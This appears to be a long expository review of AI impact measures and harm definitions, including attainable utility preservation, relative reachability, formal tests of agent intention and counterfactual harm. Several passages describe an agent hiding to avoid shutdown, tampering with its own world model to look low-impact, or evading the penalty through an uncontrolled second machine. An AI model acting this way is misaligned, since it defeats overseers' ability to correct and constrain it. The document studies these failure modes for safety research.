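R(s, a) is the task reward and λ is the weight. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now and then pursues goal i as well as it can. Dividing by the scale stops the penalty from growing just because the designer wrote the auxiliary goals in larger units.

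For example, suppose the delivery robot has three auxiliary goals and is choosing its next move.

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after smashing through | Value after stepping round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the vase on the windowsill | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Return to the charger | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Reach the far wall | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. Smashing through changes the three values by 10, 0 and 1, so its penalty is 11/20 = 0.55. Stepping round changes them by 0, 1 and 1, so its penalty is 2/20 = 0.10. At λ = 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the robot loses about 0.37 points for smashing through and 0.07 for stepping round. It will smash through only if doing so earns at least 0.30 more task reward than stepping round.

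Getting closer to the far wall counts as an impact even though it harms nobody. AUP penalises gains as well as losses, and Turner and colleagues explain why using the example of an agent that expects people to shut it down. Hiding in the factory would keep the agent running, so its attainable utility for almost every goal would be higher than if it did nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding. However, a penalty on all change would also apply to a robot that mended a broken vase, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty can hold an agent back from improving things.

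The scale also makes the effect of a high weight, λ, easy to calculate. In Turner and colleagues' test worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. The agent can achieve nothing afterwards, so every auxiliary value drops to 0 and the penalty before scaling equals the scale. The reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues say λ can be read loosely as the designer's suspicion that the task reward is wrong.

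Under certain conditions, relative reachability is a special case of this approach. It has one auxiliary goal for each state, which is to reach that state, and it counts only losses.

### The future-task reward

In later work, Krakovna's group started from the reason people mind side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, observe that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase cannot go on to put flowers in it. They therefore add a bonus for remaining able to carry out future tasks:

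bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ over i of F(i) × Vᵢ(s).

In each future task i, the agent has to reach a particular state. F(i) is the probability that the agent is given task i, which is 1/n if there are n states. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to complete task i from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't, which treats γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. β is the weight on future tasks, and Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its current task.

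A plain bonus of this kind gives the agent a reason to meddle. If a person is about to eat some food, every future task that involves the food is about to become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. To prevent this, the 2020 paper adds an imaginary second agent that has followed a default course, such as doing nothing. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one collects its reward only when both have finished. The value becomes

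Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)],

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps needed from the real agent's state s and the imaginary agent's state s′.

If γ is 0.9, and the imaginary agent needs one step while the real one needs three, the real agent gets 0.9³ = 0.729 instead of a possible 0.9, a loss of 0.171. If the real agent needs one step and the imaginary one needs three, the real agent still gets 0.729, but that is the most it could get, so being quicker adds nothing to its reward. If the food will be eaten anyway, the imaginary agent never finishes and the real agent gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to interfere.

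The loss of 0.171 equals the penalty that relative reachability would assign to that state. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods create the same incentives in deterministic environments. The 2020 version replaces the problem of defining side effects with the simpler problem of specifying possible future tasks.

### Choosing goals without knowing human goals

Designers who knew exactly what people wanted could write it into the task reward and would not need a penalty. Turner and colleagues argue that designers can choose auxiliary goals without that knowledge. They describe design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, see the agent make mistakes and correct the reward. Until the reward is corrected, the agent should avoid reducing its ability to do well on the corrected version.

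An agent that preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to achieve the right one, if its abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, someone who goes hiking cannot get to the airport as quickly, even though hiking has nothing to do with flying. A factory robot that wrecks an expensive machine makes it harder to produce any kind of widget the machine could make, including whichever kind the designers turn out to want.

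Turner and colleagues relied heavily on the idea that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are linked. They drew their auxiliary goals at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1, and did not assume that the correct goal was among them. Five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in one of their small grid worlds, which they take as evidence of the link.

They expect that choosing the auxiliary goals less randomly will help in more complicated settings. A company might train a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use those three skills as auxiliary goals when it gives the robot a more ambitious job. The company doesn't have to list the possible accidents, but it still uses some knowledge of what matters in its factory. Similarly, the future-task method gives every state an equal chance of being the next goal, but Krakovna and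 colleagues suggest learning those chances from human feedback instead.

### The agent's abilities and people's abilities

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward all measure what the agent can do, but the flower-lover cares about what she can do herself. Using the agent's abilities in place of hers makes sense if the agent will work for her later, or if both depend on the same things, such as an intact vase and a clear floor.

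The assumption fails when an action affects the agent's options differently from other people's. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key can still reach every state it could reach before, so undiscounted relative reachability gives it a score of 0, even though the person on the other side can no longer get out. A measure can also overstate impact. A robot that switches itself off loses all its attainable utility, which AUP treats as a very large impact, though it may not affect anyone else.

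Naiff and Goel point out that a sufficiently powerful agent can make drastic changes and still be able to reach almost any state it likes, so a measure that counts only reductions in that ability may not restrain it. AUP penalises gains in power, but Naiff and Goel describe Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent can avoid this penalty by building a second machine that it does not control, because that machine's abilities do not count as the agent's own. Persuading a human to do the work would have the same effect.

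Armstrong and Levinstein's list of physical variables does not have this gap. If the second machine disturbs the stock exchange, the disturbance shows up in the comparison no matter which machine caused it. But somebody has to choose the variables, and they do not directly measure what anyone can achieve.

### What the formulas need to know about the agent

The two delivery robots in the first room have the same policy, although one is in a hurry and the other was built to destroy vases. Relative reachability gives both robots a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the vase, because it depends only on which states each robot can reach before and after. The future-task reward uses the same information. AUP gives both a penalty of 0.55, assuming the values in the table. Its formula refers to goals, but Qᵢ is what the robot could achieve if it took up goal i, regardless of the goal it is pursuing. Some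 later versions of AUP use the agent's own goal.

These three measures pass the same-policy test if they are calculated from how the room actually works, and if "the same world" includes the same available actions. The second condition matters because a robot with a tube of glue it never uses can still reach states where the vase is whole, so it would get a lower score than a robot without glue, even if the two always behaved alike.

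In practice the agent calculates the impact score itself, so the score depends on its beliefs. The agent in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments starts by assuming that it cannot get from any state to any other, and revises this as it gains experience. Two robots with the same policy but different experience could therefore give the same breakage different scores. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty depends on beliefs by definition, because it uses the AI's own probabilities. All four measures can fail the test in this way, but if two agents have the same policy, abilities and beliefs, they get the same impact score even if their aims differ.

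If designers choose the highest penalty weight at which each robot still does its job, two robots with different jobs may get different weights. They would then lose different amounts of reward for the same impact.

Whether the penalty works also depends on the agent's aims, because the penalty changes behaviour only if the agent pursues the objective that contains it. Such an agent has a motive to tamper with how the penalty is calculated. Naiff and Goel warn that it could alter its own model of the world so that its actions appear to have little impact, which would leave it free to do more. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but they do not find this fully reassuring.

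A recent extension of AUP makes the role of beliefs explicit. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, covers agents that see only part of their world and have to estimate the rest. The penalty is

(1/k) × Σ over i of | E[uᵢ | b∅] − E[uᵢ | b′] |,

where k is the number of auxiliary functions, uᵢ gives each state a score between 0 and 1, b′ is the agent's belief about the state of the world after it acts, and b∅ is what it would believe after doing nothing. One auxiliary function might be 1 when the off switch works and 0 when it doesn't. If the agent thinks the switch is 90% likely to work if it does nothing and 60% likely to work if it acts, that function adds 0.3 to the sum.

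Nayebi ranks this penalty above the task but below deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, and telling the truth. The weights must be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure higher in the ranking. This is hard when the smallest impacts are close to zero, so Nayebi suggests rounding them up or ignoring those below a threshold. The proofs assume that designers can specify or learn all five parts of the objective accurately enough, and Nayebi does not present the framework as ready for use in current language models.

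Another of Nayebi's auxiliary functions is 1 if the agent's own values are unchanged and 0 otherwise. An agent that rewrote its values without altering its behaviour would get a higher penalty than one that kept them. AUP can therefore depend on the agent's aims if the designer chooses an auxiliary function that refers to them.

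## The case for judging an agent by what it is trying to do

An impact measure gives an agent's aims a small role if its auxiliary function checks the agent's values. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines alignment entirely by the AI's aims. An AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, which researchers now call intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano described the stereotypical failure as an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity, perhaps because it wants a lot of paperclips in the long run while people want to flourish.

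Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that the employer will mind. The assistant could even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples for someone who secretly prefers oranges is also aligned, if they were trying to get what that person wanted. They would also try to find out which fruit the person preferred, if the choice mattered enough to justify the interruption.

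By this standard, a well-meaning robot can still count as aligned after breaking a vase that its model of the room left out, even though the flower-lover is 0.6 worse off. Christiano accepts this because he considers bad motives the more urgent problem, and thinks they probably need different techniques from the other problems. Some of his readers doubted that the urgent problems could be separated so cleanly from the rest. An AI that sincerely wanted to help might still give people power faster than their judgement could develop, or convince them of a wrong philosophical argument.

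### Environments nobody has modelled

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued for intention in a discussion with Turner about non-obstruction, the condition that switching the AI on does not lower anyone's attainable utility for any goal in S. In his account, designers might start by wanting an AI that is good for their goals. They don't know exactly what those goals are, so they look for an AI that would be good whatever the goals turned out to be. They also don't know how to get an AI to infer goals well, so they settle for one that leaves people in control of which goals to pursue. Non-obstruction is this last aim stated in terms of outcomes, while Christiano states it in terms of how to design a mind that would probably leave people in control in any environment.

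Shah stresses the words "in any environment". Calculating V(P, on) requires knowing the rules of the game that the human and the AI are playing. Turner could write down those rules for pancakes, donuts and dogs, but nobody can do so for the world. A low impact score in one room also doesn't guarantee a low score in a hospital, where different things are fragile. A robot trying not to upset anyone has a reason to find out what is fragile in the hospital, even if its designers never thought about hospitals.

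Turner agreed, saying that a capable agent's impact would depend less on its environment if the agent were intent aligned, and that he had left this out of his essay for brevity. He and Shah disagreed more about how useful the rest of the framework was. Shah thought Turner's conclusions, such as the value of limiting impact, made most sense if the danger came from AIs that maximise the wrong objective, which he did not think was the best way to picture the danger. Turner replied that he had analysed only the consequences of a policy and had not assumed that the AI maximised anything.

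Turner's claim depends on the word "capable", because a robot's good intentions are useful in a strange hospital only if it can learn how the hospital works. Christiano goes further and says that it may not be meaningful to ask whether an AI is aligned with a person if it is too limited to recognise or communicate with them.

Shah also argued that intent alignment offers more than non-obstruction, because an AI that tries to help makes people's lives better, while a non-obstructive one, like a rock, may only avoid making them worse. Turner agreed that intent alignment was the stronger condition and said he had never meant otherwise. Shah then made a similar claim for corrigibility, arguing that if an AI moves slowly enough, people can keep correcting it until it helps them. He pointed to a proof that, in one mathematical model, a suitable human strategy guarantees a gain. Turner thought something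 like this was true but expected it to depend on further conditions, including how intelligent the humans were and which goals were in S.

The rock example shows that non-obstruction is a weak condition, but designers can strengthen it without mentioning intention by requiring V(P, on) to be higher than V(P, off), which is Turner's definition of impact alignment with P. Shah's argument about unmodelled environments is harder to answer this way, because the stricter inequality still requires somebody to know how the environment works.

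### The accidental bomb and the people already doomed

Turner himself raised two cases in which non-obstruction seems to give the wrong answer. In one, switching on a friendly AI sets off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents, so the AI counts as obstructive. In the other, an unfriendly AI is about to arrive and kill everyone. People switch on a different AI, which kills them first, and this AI counts as non-obstructive because they would have died anyway.

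Turner replied that both answers are correct about impact. Activating the friendly AI does leave people worse off, and the killer leaves them no worse off than they would have been otherwise. The answers seem wrong because people are also judging what each AI was trying to do. Turner treats this separately as intent non-obstruction, a property that only the friendly AI has.

Another possible reply is to measure expected effects instead of actual ones. V(P, on) is already an expected value, but Turner calculates it from how the game really works, so accidents that are bound to happen have a probability of 1. Suppose that a person's attainable utility for a goal is 50 with the friendly AI off and 60 with it on, and that the bomb would reduce it to 0. The actual impact is 0 − 50 = −50. If someone judging beforehand puts the chance of the accident at one in a million, the expected value with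 the AI on is 0.999999 × 60, or just under 60, and the expected impact is about +10. Even the remaining risk may cancel out, because leaving the AI off might also set off a bomb through some other chain of accidents.

An impact measure based on expected effects therefore excludes the accidental bomb without referring to what the AI wants. If somebody knew that the bomb was wired to the AI's power switch, the measure would count the bomb's effects in full.

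The designers still have to decide whose expectations to use, since the AI's own forecasts may be poor. Ashton describes a similar problem in law, where direct and oblique intent depend on what the accused foresaw, while negligence depends on what they should have foreseen by an outside standard, such as that of a reasonable person. Designers could likewise use a reasonable observer's forecast. But they should average only over chance events in the world and keep the AI's actual policy fixed. If they also averaged over their guesses about the policy, an AI with a well-hidden plan to harm people would get a good score because nobody expected the plan.

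Averaging doesn't help when people are already doomed, because the forecast is that they will die whether the new AI is on or off. A time limit can help. Suppose the unfriendly AI is three months away and the calculation covers only the next month, one of the limits Turner suggested. People can then achieve a month's worth of their goals with the new AI off and almost nothing if it is on and kills them, so the new AI counts as obstructive. It would still pass if it killed them only a few hours before the unfriendly AI would have.

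Measuring expected effects also creates a difficulty that measuring actual effects doesn't. Ashton discusses an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits his target, lawyers say he intended to kill, however unlikely the hit was, because otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. If the shot has a 1% chance of killing someone, a measure of expected effects scores it half as high as a careless driving manoeuvre with a 2% chance. Most people would rather be near the driver than the assassin, partly because the assassin may shoot again. A hundred such shots would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one hit. The comparison looks reasonable again once the measure covers everything the assassin's policy would lead him to do.

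### A formal test for intention

Christiano admits that his definition is extremely imprecise, partly because it's unclear how to apply words such as "intention" and "motive" to an AI. He thinks "what the person wants" is even harder to define. Ward and colleagues address the first difficulty in three steps. They start with the rule they applied to Bob's garage, which says that an agent intended an effect if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to produce that effect.

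Their example of a surgical robot shows why the rule depends on the agent's reasons and not on the results. A patient with a brain tumour will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. Suppose that surgery gives a 10% chance of survival and that the robot values survival at 1 and death at 0, so operating is worth 0.1 and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot operates and the patient dies. The test for whether the robot intended the death is whether it would still operate if doing nothing also guaranteed death. Doing nothing would still be worth 0, which is less than 0.1, so the robot would still operate. It therefore did not intend the death, even though the surgery caused it. If doing nothing guaranteed survival instead, it would be worth 1 and the robot would have no reason to operate, so the robot did intend the patient to survive.

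The next step is to handle agents that have several reasons for one action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 1, so donating is worth 12 − 1 = 11. If she could have one of the benefits without donating, keeping her money would be worth 4, and with two it would be worth 8. Keeping it would be at least as good as donating only if she got all three, worth 12. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if the agent got them anyway, and say that Alice intended everything in that set. The charity also puts her on its mailing list, but the newsletter doesn't have to be in the set, so she did not intend to receive it.

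The last step restricts the test to the circumstances in which the agent made a difference. For example, a spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a submarine never receives the signal and enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened anyway.

In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes in a set Y, in the circumstances W, if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

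E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed in W as it would be under π],

and no smaller Y or W would do. U is the agent's utility. For the surgical robot, π is operating and π̂ is doing nothing. W contains only the cases in which surgery would succeed, which have a probability of 10%. If the patient also survived without surgery in exactly those cases, doing nothing would be worth 0.1, the same as operating, and so the condition holds.

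Under this definition, the AI that kills people who were already doomed does not clearly intend their deaths. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that it believes would be the same whatever it did. If the AI expects everyone to be dead by winter whatever it does, it does not intend that they be dead by winter, even if it kills them itself. It may intend that they die this week, if the earlier date is useful to it. The answer depends on how precisely we describe the outcome, much as the answer under non-obstruction depends on the time limit.

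### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

Ashton takes his definitions from criminal law, which treats more effects as intentional. Under his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. If the agent did not explicitly aim at the result, Ashton infers an aim when the agent passed over an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. He defends this by comparing it to how courts infer intent, since they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. If a man knowingly points a loaded gun at someone's head and fires, a court would conclude that he meant to do harm.

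If this second test is read literally, many side effects would count as aims. The hurried delivery robot would directly intend to break the vase, because it could have gone round it. Bob would directly intend to burn Alice's car. Yet Ashton presents direct intent as stricter than oblique intent, which exists to cover side effects like these.

An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it directly intends something else and is almost certain that the side effect will follow, either from the action or from the intended result. The second possibility covers a man who plants a bomb on an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that it has only a 10% chance of exploding. He obliquely intends to kill the passengers because, although planting the bomb probably won't kill them, the explosion he needs in order to collect the money almost certainly would. This is true even if the bomb fails or the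 police sold him a fake, because Ashton judges intent by what the agent believed when it acted.

An agent has ulterior intent if it would intend a certain result in some foreseeable situation and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. This commitment is hard to prove in people, but an algorithm that has stopped learning and follows a fixed policy has arguably made all its commitments by the time its operators deploy it. The vase-destroying robot, for example, has ulterior intent to chase a vase if someone moves it off the robot's path next week. Ashton observes that such an AI might count as committing a crime when it is switched on, before it has done any harm.

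| Kind of intention | What an assessor has to find out | Did the hurried robot intend to break a vase it knew about? |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues' formal definition | The agent's utilities, its beliefs about causes, and its alternatives | No. It would take the same route if the vase were sure to break anyway. |
| Direct intent | Its alternatives and forecasts, and either its aim or whether it passed over a safer action | No, if the assessor looks for an explicit aim. Yes, if passing over a safer route is enough. |
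| Oblique intent | That it intended something, and which side effects it was almost certain would follow | Yes. |
| Ulterior intent | What it is committed to doing in situations that it foresees | Only for vases that it would deliberately break later. |

Oblique intent is the easiest of these to establish because it doesn't require knowing exactly what the agent wanted. It is also the closest to a measure of effects, because it depends mostly on what the agent predicted would happen. The agent must still have an aim, but it can be almost anything.

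### Inferring intention from behaviour

The beliefs of a real AI system are difficult to read, so Ward and colleagues add a definition that depends only on behaviour. Under this definition, if an agent changes its policy when an outcome is guaranteed in advance, it was acting at least partly to bring that outcome about. For example, someone who stops watering her plants once they are certain to grow was watering them to make them grow.

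Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with their original one if the agent finds the best policy after any change to its environment and switches policies only when it gains by switching. Real systems meet these conditions at best only approximately.

One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went to the coin wherever it was instead of heading for the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that only this second agent intended to get the coin. They note that a complete test would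 have to fix every relevant combination of outcomes, which is impractical. Strictly, the experiment shows that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent's behaviour.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the question added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the first answer was meant to get the user medical attention. In another test, they gave the model the goal of making a user say "banana". The model stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

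A third test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was fixed, so the definition implies that it had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach the user to make it. Or the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the original translation may have been intentional. The test cannot separate these explanations, because the added sentence could have changed the model's beliefs or goals as well as the outcome.

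### Permissible acts and bad motives

The disagreement over impact measures resembles an older one in ethics about the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects but not as means. Under this doctrine, whether an act is allowed can depend on the agent's intention, even if the harm is the same.

Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected the doctrine of double effect, which holds that whether an act is permissible can depend on the agent's intention. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory with a children's hospital nearby. She thought it would be absurd to tell him that it depends on what he would intend when he dropped the bombs. He needs to think about the factory, the hospital and the war, and examining his motives will not help him decide. T. M. Scanlon thought the doctrine appeals to people because they confuse two questions. Someone deciding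 what to do asks which considerations count for and against an act, while someone judging an agent asks how well the agent responded to those considerations. Scanlon thought that intention belongs mainly to the second question, so a permissible act can still reflect badly on the person who does it.

A defender of double effect can answer that the terror bomber's aim affects what else he will do. If the civilians move to another town, he has a reason to follow them, and the tactical bomber doesn't. Thomson and Scanlon can accept that this difference is important but treat it as a difference in how many deaths to expect. Scanlon allowed that intention can indirectly affect whether an act is permissible, when it helps predict what someone will do.

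For an impact measure, that indirect role is probably the important one. People deciding whether to switch on an AI are in the pilot's position, because the choice is theirs and they need to know what will follow from it. Blaming the AI is less useful to them. *SHAPE*, a framework for judging when influence is unethical (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), reports that most machine ethicists and policymakers seem to hold the designers or operators morally responsible for what an autonomous system does. If that is right, a bad motive in the AI matters mainly as a warning about its future behaviour.

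### What an agent's aims add to its policy

Turner's formula uses the AI's complete policy, including what it would do if someone moved the vase, fixed the outcome in advance or gave it a chance to take control. Anyone with that policy could work out the AI's intentions, in the behavioural sense, by looking up how it would respond to each change, so intention would add nothing to the score.

Nobody knows a capable AI's complete policy, and a sample of its behaviour may not reveal its aims. Suppose an observer has watched one of the two delivery robots break the vase in the first room and thinks it is equally likely to be the hurried robot or the destroyer. In a room where the vase stands off the path, the hurried robot would cause a loss of 0 and the destroyer a loss of 0.6, so the observer expects a loss of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. If the observer learned the robot's aim before it entered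 this room, the estimate would change to 0 or 0.6.

The evidence is only as reliable as the observer's method of discovering the agent's aim. Christiano warns against assuming that an AI wants whatever its designers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, the designers of the first CoinRun agent rewarded it for reaching coins, but it learned to run to the right. The researchers discovered this by moving the coin, which gave them a more informative sample of behaviour. Ashton hopes that assessors will also be able to look inside an algorithm, as they can't with a person, although Ward and colleagues consider this difficult with current systems.

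Turner and Shah could therefore agree on the impact of any AI whose policy they knew completely. Shah's case for intention concerns situations that nobody has tested or modelled. It holds only if an AI's aims are easier to establish than its effects and vary less from one environment to the next.

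## The case for measuring harm by human values

Judging whether an AI's effects are good or bad requires knowing what the people affected want, even when the AI's complete policy and all of its aims are known. Some researchers therefore hold that an impact measure can leave out the agent's intentions but not those people's values. Their main argument is that a value-neutral measure penalises good changes along with bad ones.

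Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant. Its designers reward it for production and penalise it for the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. Suppose one reaction releases a tonne of toxic waste a day, while an equally productive one releases three tonnes of oxygen. The AI chooses the toxic reaction because its waste weighs less. Scaling the penalty up or down doesn't help, since a very large penalty makes the AI shut down the plant and any smaller one still favours the toxic reaction. An impact penalty would also discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it could do so at no cost.

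Mass is a crude measure, and a penalty based on what people or agents can achieve would probably do better, because poison interferes with many goals. But the objection would still apply. If a laboratory robot destroyed the last sample of a deadly virus, every state in which the virus exists would become permanently unreachable. Relative reachability would penalise this for the same reason that it penalises breaking a vase. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers still need some notion of which effects are valuable. Designers can build one into attainable utility preservation through their choice of auxiliary goals, but nobody has worked out how to choose those goals well enough to cover every situation.

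### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put the affected person's values directly into the formula. They start from a widely held philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. To make "without it" precise, they compare the action with a specified alternative, the default action. In simplified form, the harm is

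harm = Σ over y* of P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

Here a is the agent's action and y is what actually happened. Each y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability that it would have, given a and y. U is the affected person's utility function. Because of the maximum with 0, only outcomes better than y count towards harm. A matching formula for benefit counts the worse ones.

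Richens and colleagues apply this to two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. If the default action is no treatment, and the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered without treatment, 100 patients fare as follows.

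| Patients out of 100 | Mild treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8, which is 0.3 more than no treatment. The risky treatment has a higher expected benefit than the mild one (0.4 rather than 0.3) but also a higher expected harm (0.1 rather than 0), so benefit minus harm is the same for both. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the mild treatment, which never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

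Turner's non-obstruction inequality would not distinguish between the two treatments. A patient who wants to survive has a 0.8 chance of surviving with either treatment and 0.5 without, so both satisfy the inequality. Counterfactual harm is stricter because it compares each patient's outcome with what would have happened to that patient without treatment, and only then averages, so a cure for one patient does not cancel the death of another.

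The drawback is that an assessor cannot work out the harm from survival rates alone. The risky treatment would harm nobody if the allergic patients would all have died without it, but 20 in 100 patients if they would all have recovered. In either case, a trial would record 80 recoveries per 100 patients with the treatment and 50 without. The assessor therefore needs a causal model of how the disease and the treatment work, although Richens and colleagues can calculate an upper limit on the harm without one.

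To make an agent avoid harm, they subtract it from the person's utility:

V = U − λ × harm,

where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. Any λ above 0 makes the mild treatment better than the risky one. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that a slightly lower dose than the most effective one could reduce harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the treatment's effect.

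This penalty differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to twenty, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises the variability of her return never makes the clever trade, because the trade doesn't reduce that variability. If it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm ignores losses the market would have caused anyway, so it never cancels. But it makes the clever trade only when λ is above about 12. Below that, the large expected gain outweighs the penalty for harm, and the assistant multiplies her stake by twenty, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 one.

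Richens and colleagues prove that no fixed scoring of actions and outcomes can work everywhere. That includes deducting extra points for deaths after the risky treatment, which might seem a simpler way to get the same caution. Under mild conditions, there is always some change in how actions lead to outcomes that would make the agent choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. The theorem does not establish how likely such a change is.

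### The golf clubs and the default action

The default action plays the same role here as the baseline in an impact penalty, and the choice of default can determine whether an action counts as harmful. In a familiar case from philosophy, Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, so if the default is to give them to him, Alice has harmed him. Most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues agree and make keeping the clubs the default, so Alice's action is the same as the default and the harm is 0.

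Now suppose that Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, so the default is that she hands them over. If having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them is worth 0, keeping them causes a harm of 1. Alice keeps the clubs and Bob ends up without them in both versions, but the scores differ because she owes him the clubs only in the second.

Medicine has similar cases. If clinical guidelines require a doctor to give the mild treatment and the doctor does nothing, the default is the mild treatment and the expected harm is 0.3, because 30 in 100 patients die who would have lived with it. A passer-by with no duty of care who also does nothing causes no harm on this measure. Richens and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default. They treat the choice as part of the question, much as a medical trial has to specify what the control group receives. The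 formula is therefore flexible, but someone has to decide what people owe one another before calculating the harm.

### Actual causes and a default utility

Comparing an action with a default can miss harm when something else would have caused the same damage. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone near two camps, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone cannot tell which camp is which, and it bombs the refugees by mistake. It seems obvious that the drone harmed the refugees, but a simple comparison with doing nothing gives a harm of 0 because they would have died anyway. Turner's measure likewise assigns no penalty to the AI that kills people who are already doomed.

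Beckers and colleagues' definition has two conditions. The person must end up below a default utility, a benchmark level of well-being for the situation. The action must also have caused this outcome, when another action would have led to a better one. The test for causation is to change the action while holding certain other facts as they actually were. The rebels never killed the refugees, because the bomb came first. If we hold that fact fixed and take away the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. If the default is that they stay alive, the drone harmed them.

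Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with an extended formula that leaves out some causal routes from an action to its outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the assessor too much freedom to get the desired answer, because no principled rule determines which routes to leave out. But they have no general rule for choosing the default utility either. In the golf-clubs case, they set it at the utility of having no clubs. They also point out that a waiter who receives no tip seems harmed in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in countries where tips aren't expected, because the default is different there.

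Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts of harm:

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where d is the default utility, u is the utility of what happened, and u′ is the utility of the better outcome that an alternative would have produced. If several alternatives qualify, they use the one that gives the largest harm. For example, suppose that the customary tip is $20 and a customer with only $5 leaves $1. If each dollar is worth one unit to the waiter, the harm is min(20, 5) − 1 = 4. A customer who left the whole $5 would do no harm, despite falling short of the custom.

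The two definitions give different counts of patients harmed by the treatments. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at being cured, since effective treatments exist, and compare each treatment with every alternative instead of only with no treatment. Under the mild treatment, 20 of 100 patients die. The risky treatment would have saved 16 of them, so Beckers and colleagues count 16 as harmed. The risky treatment kills 20, and they count all 20 as harmed, including the 10 whom the disease would have killed. Richens and colleagues count no patients as harmed by the mild treatment and 10 by the risky one.

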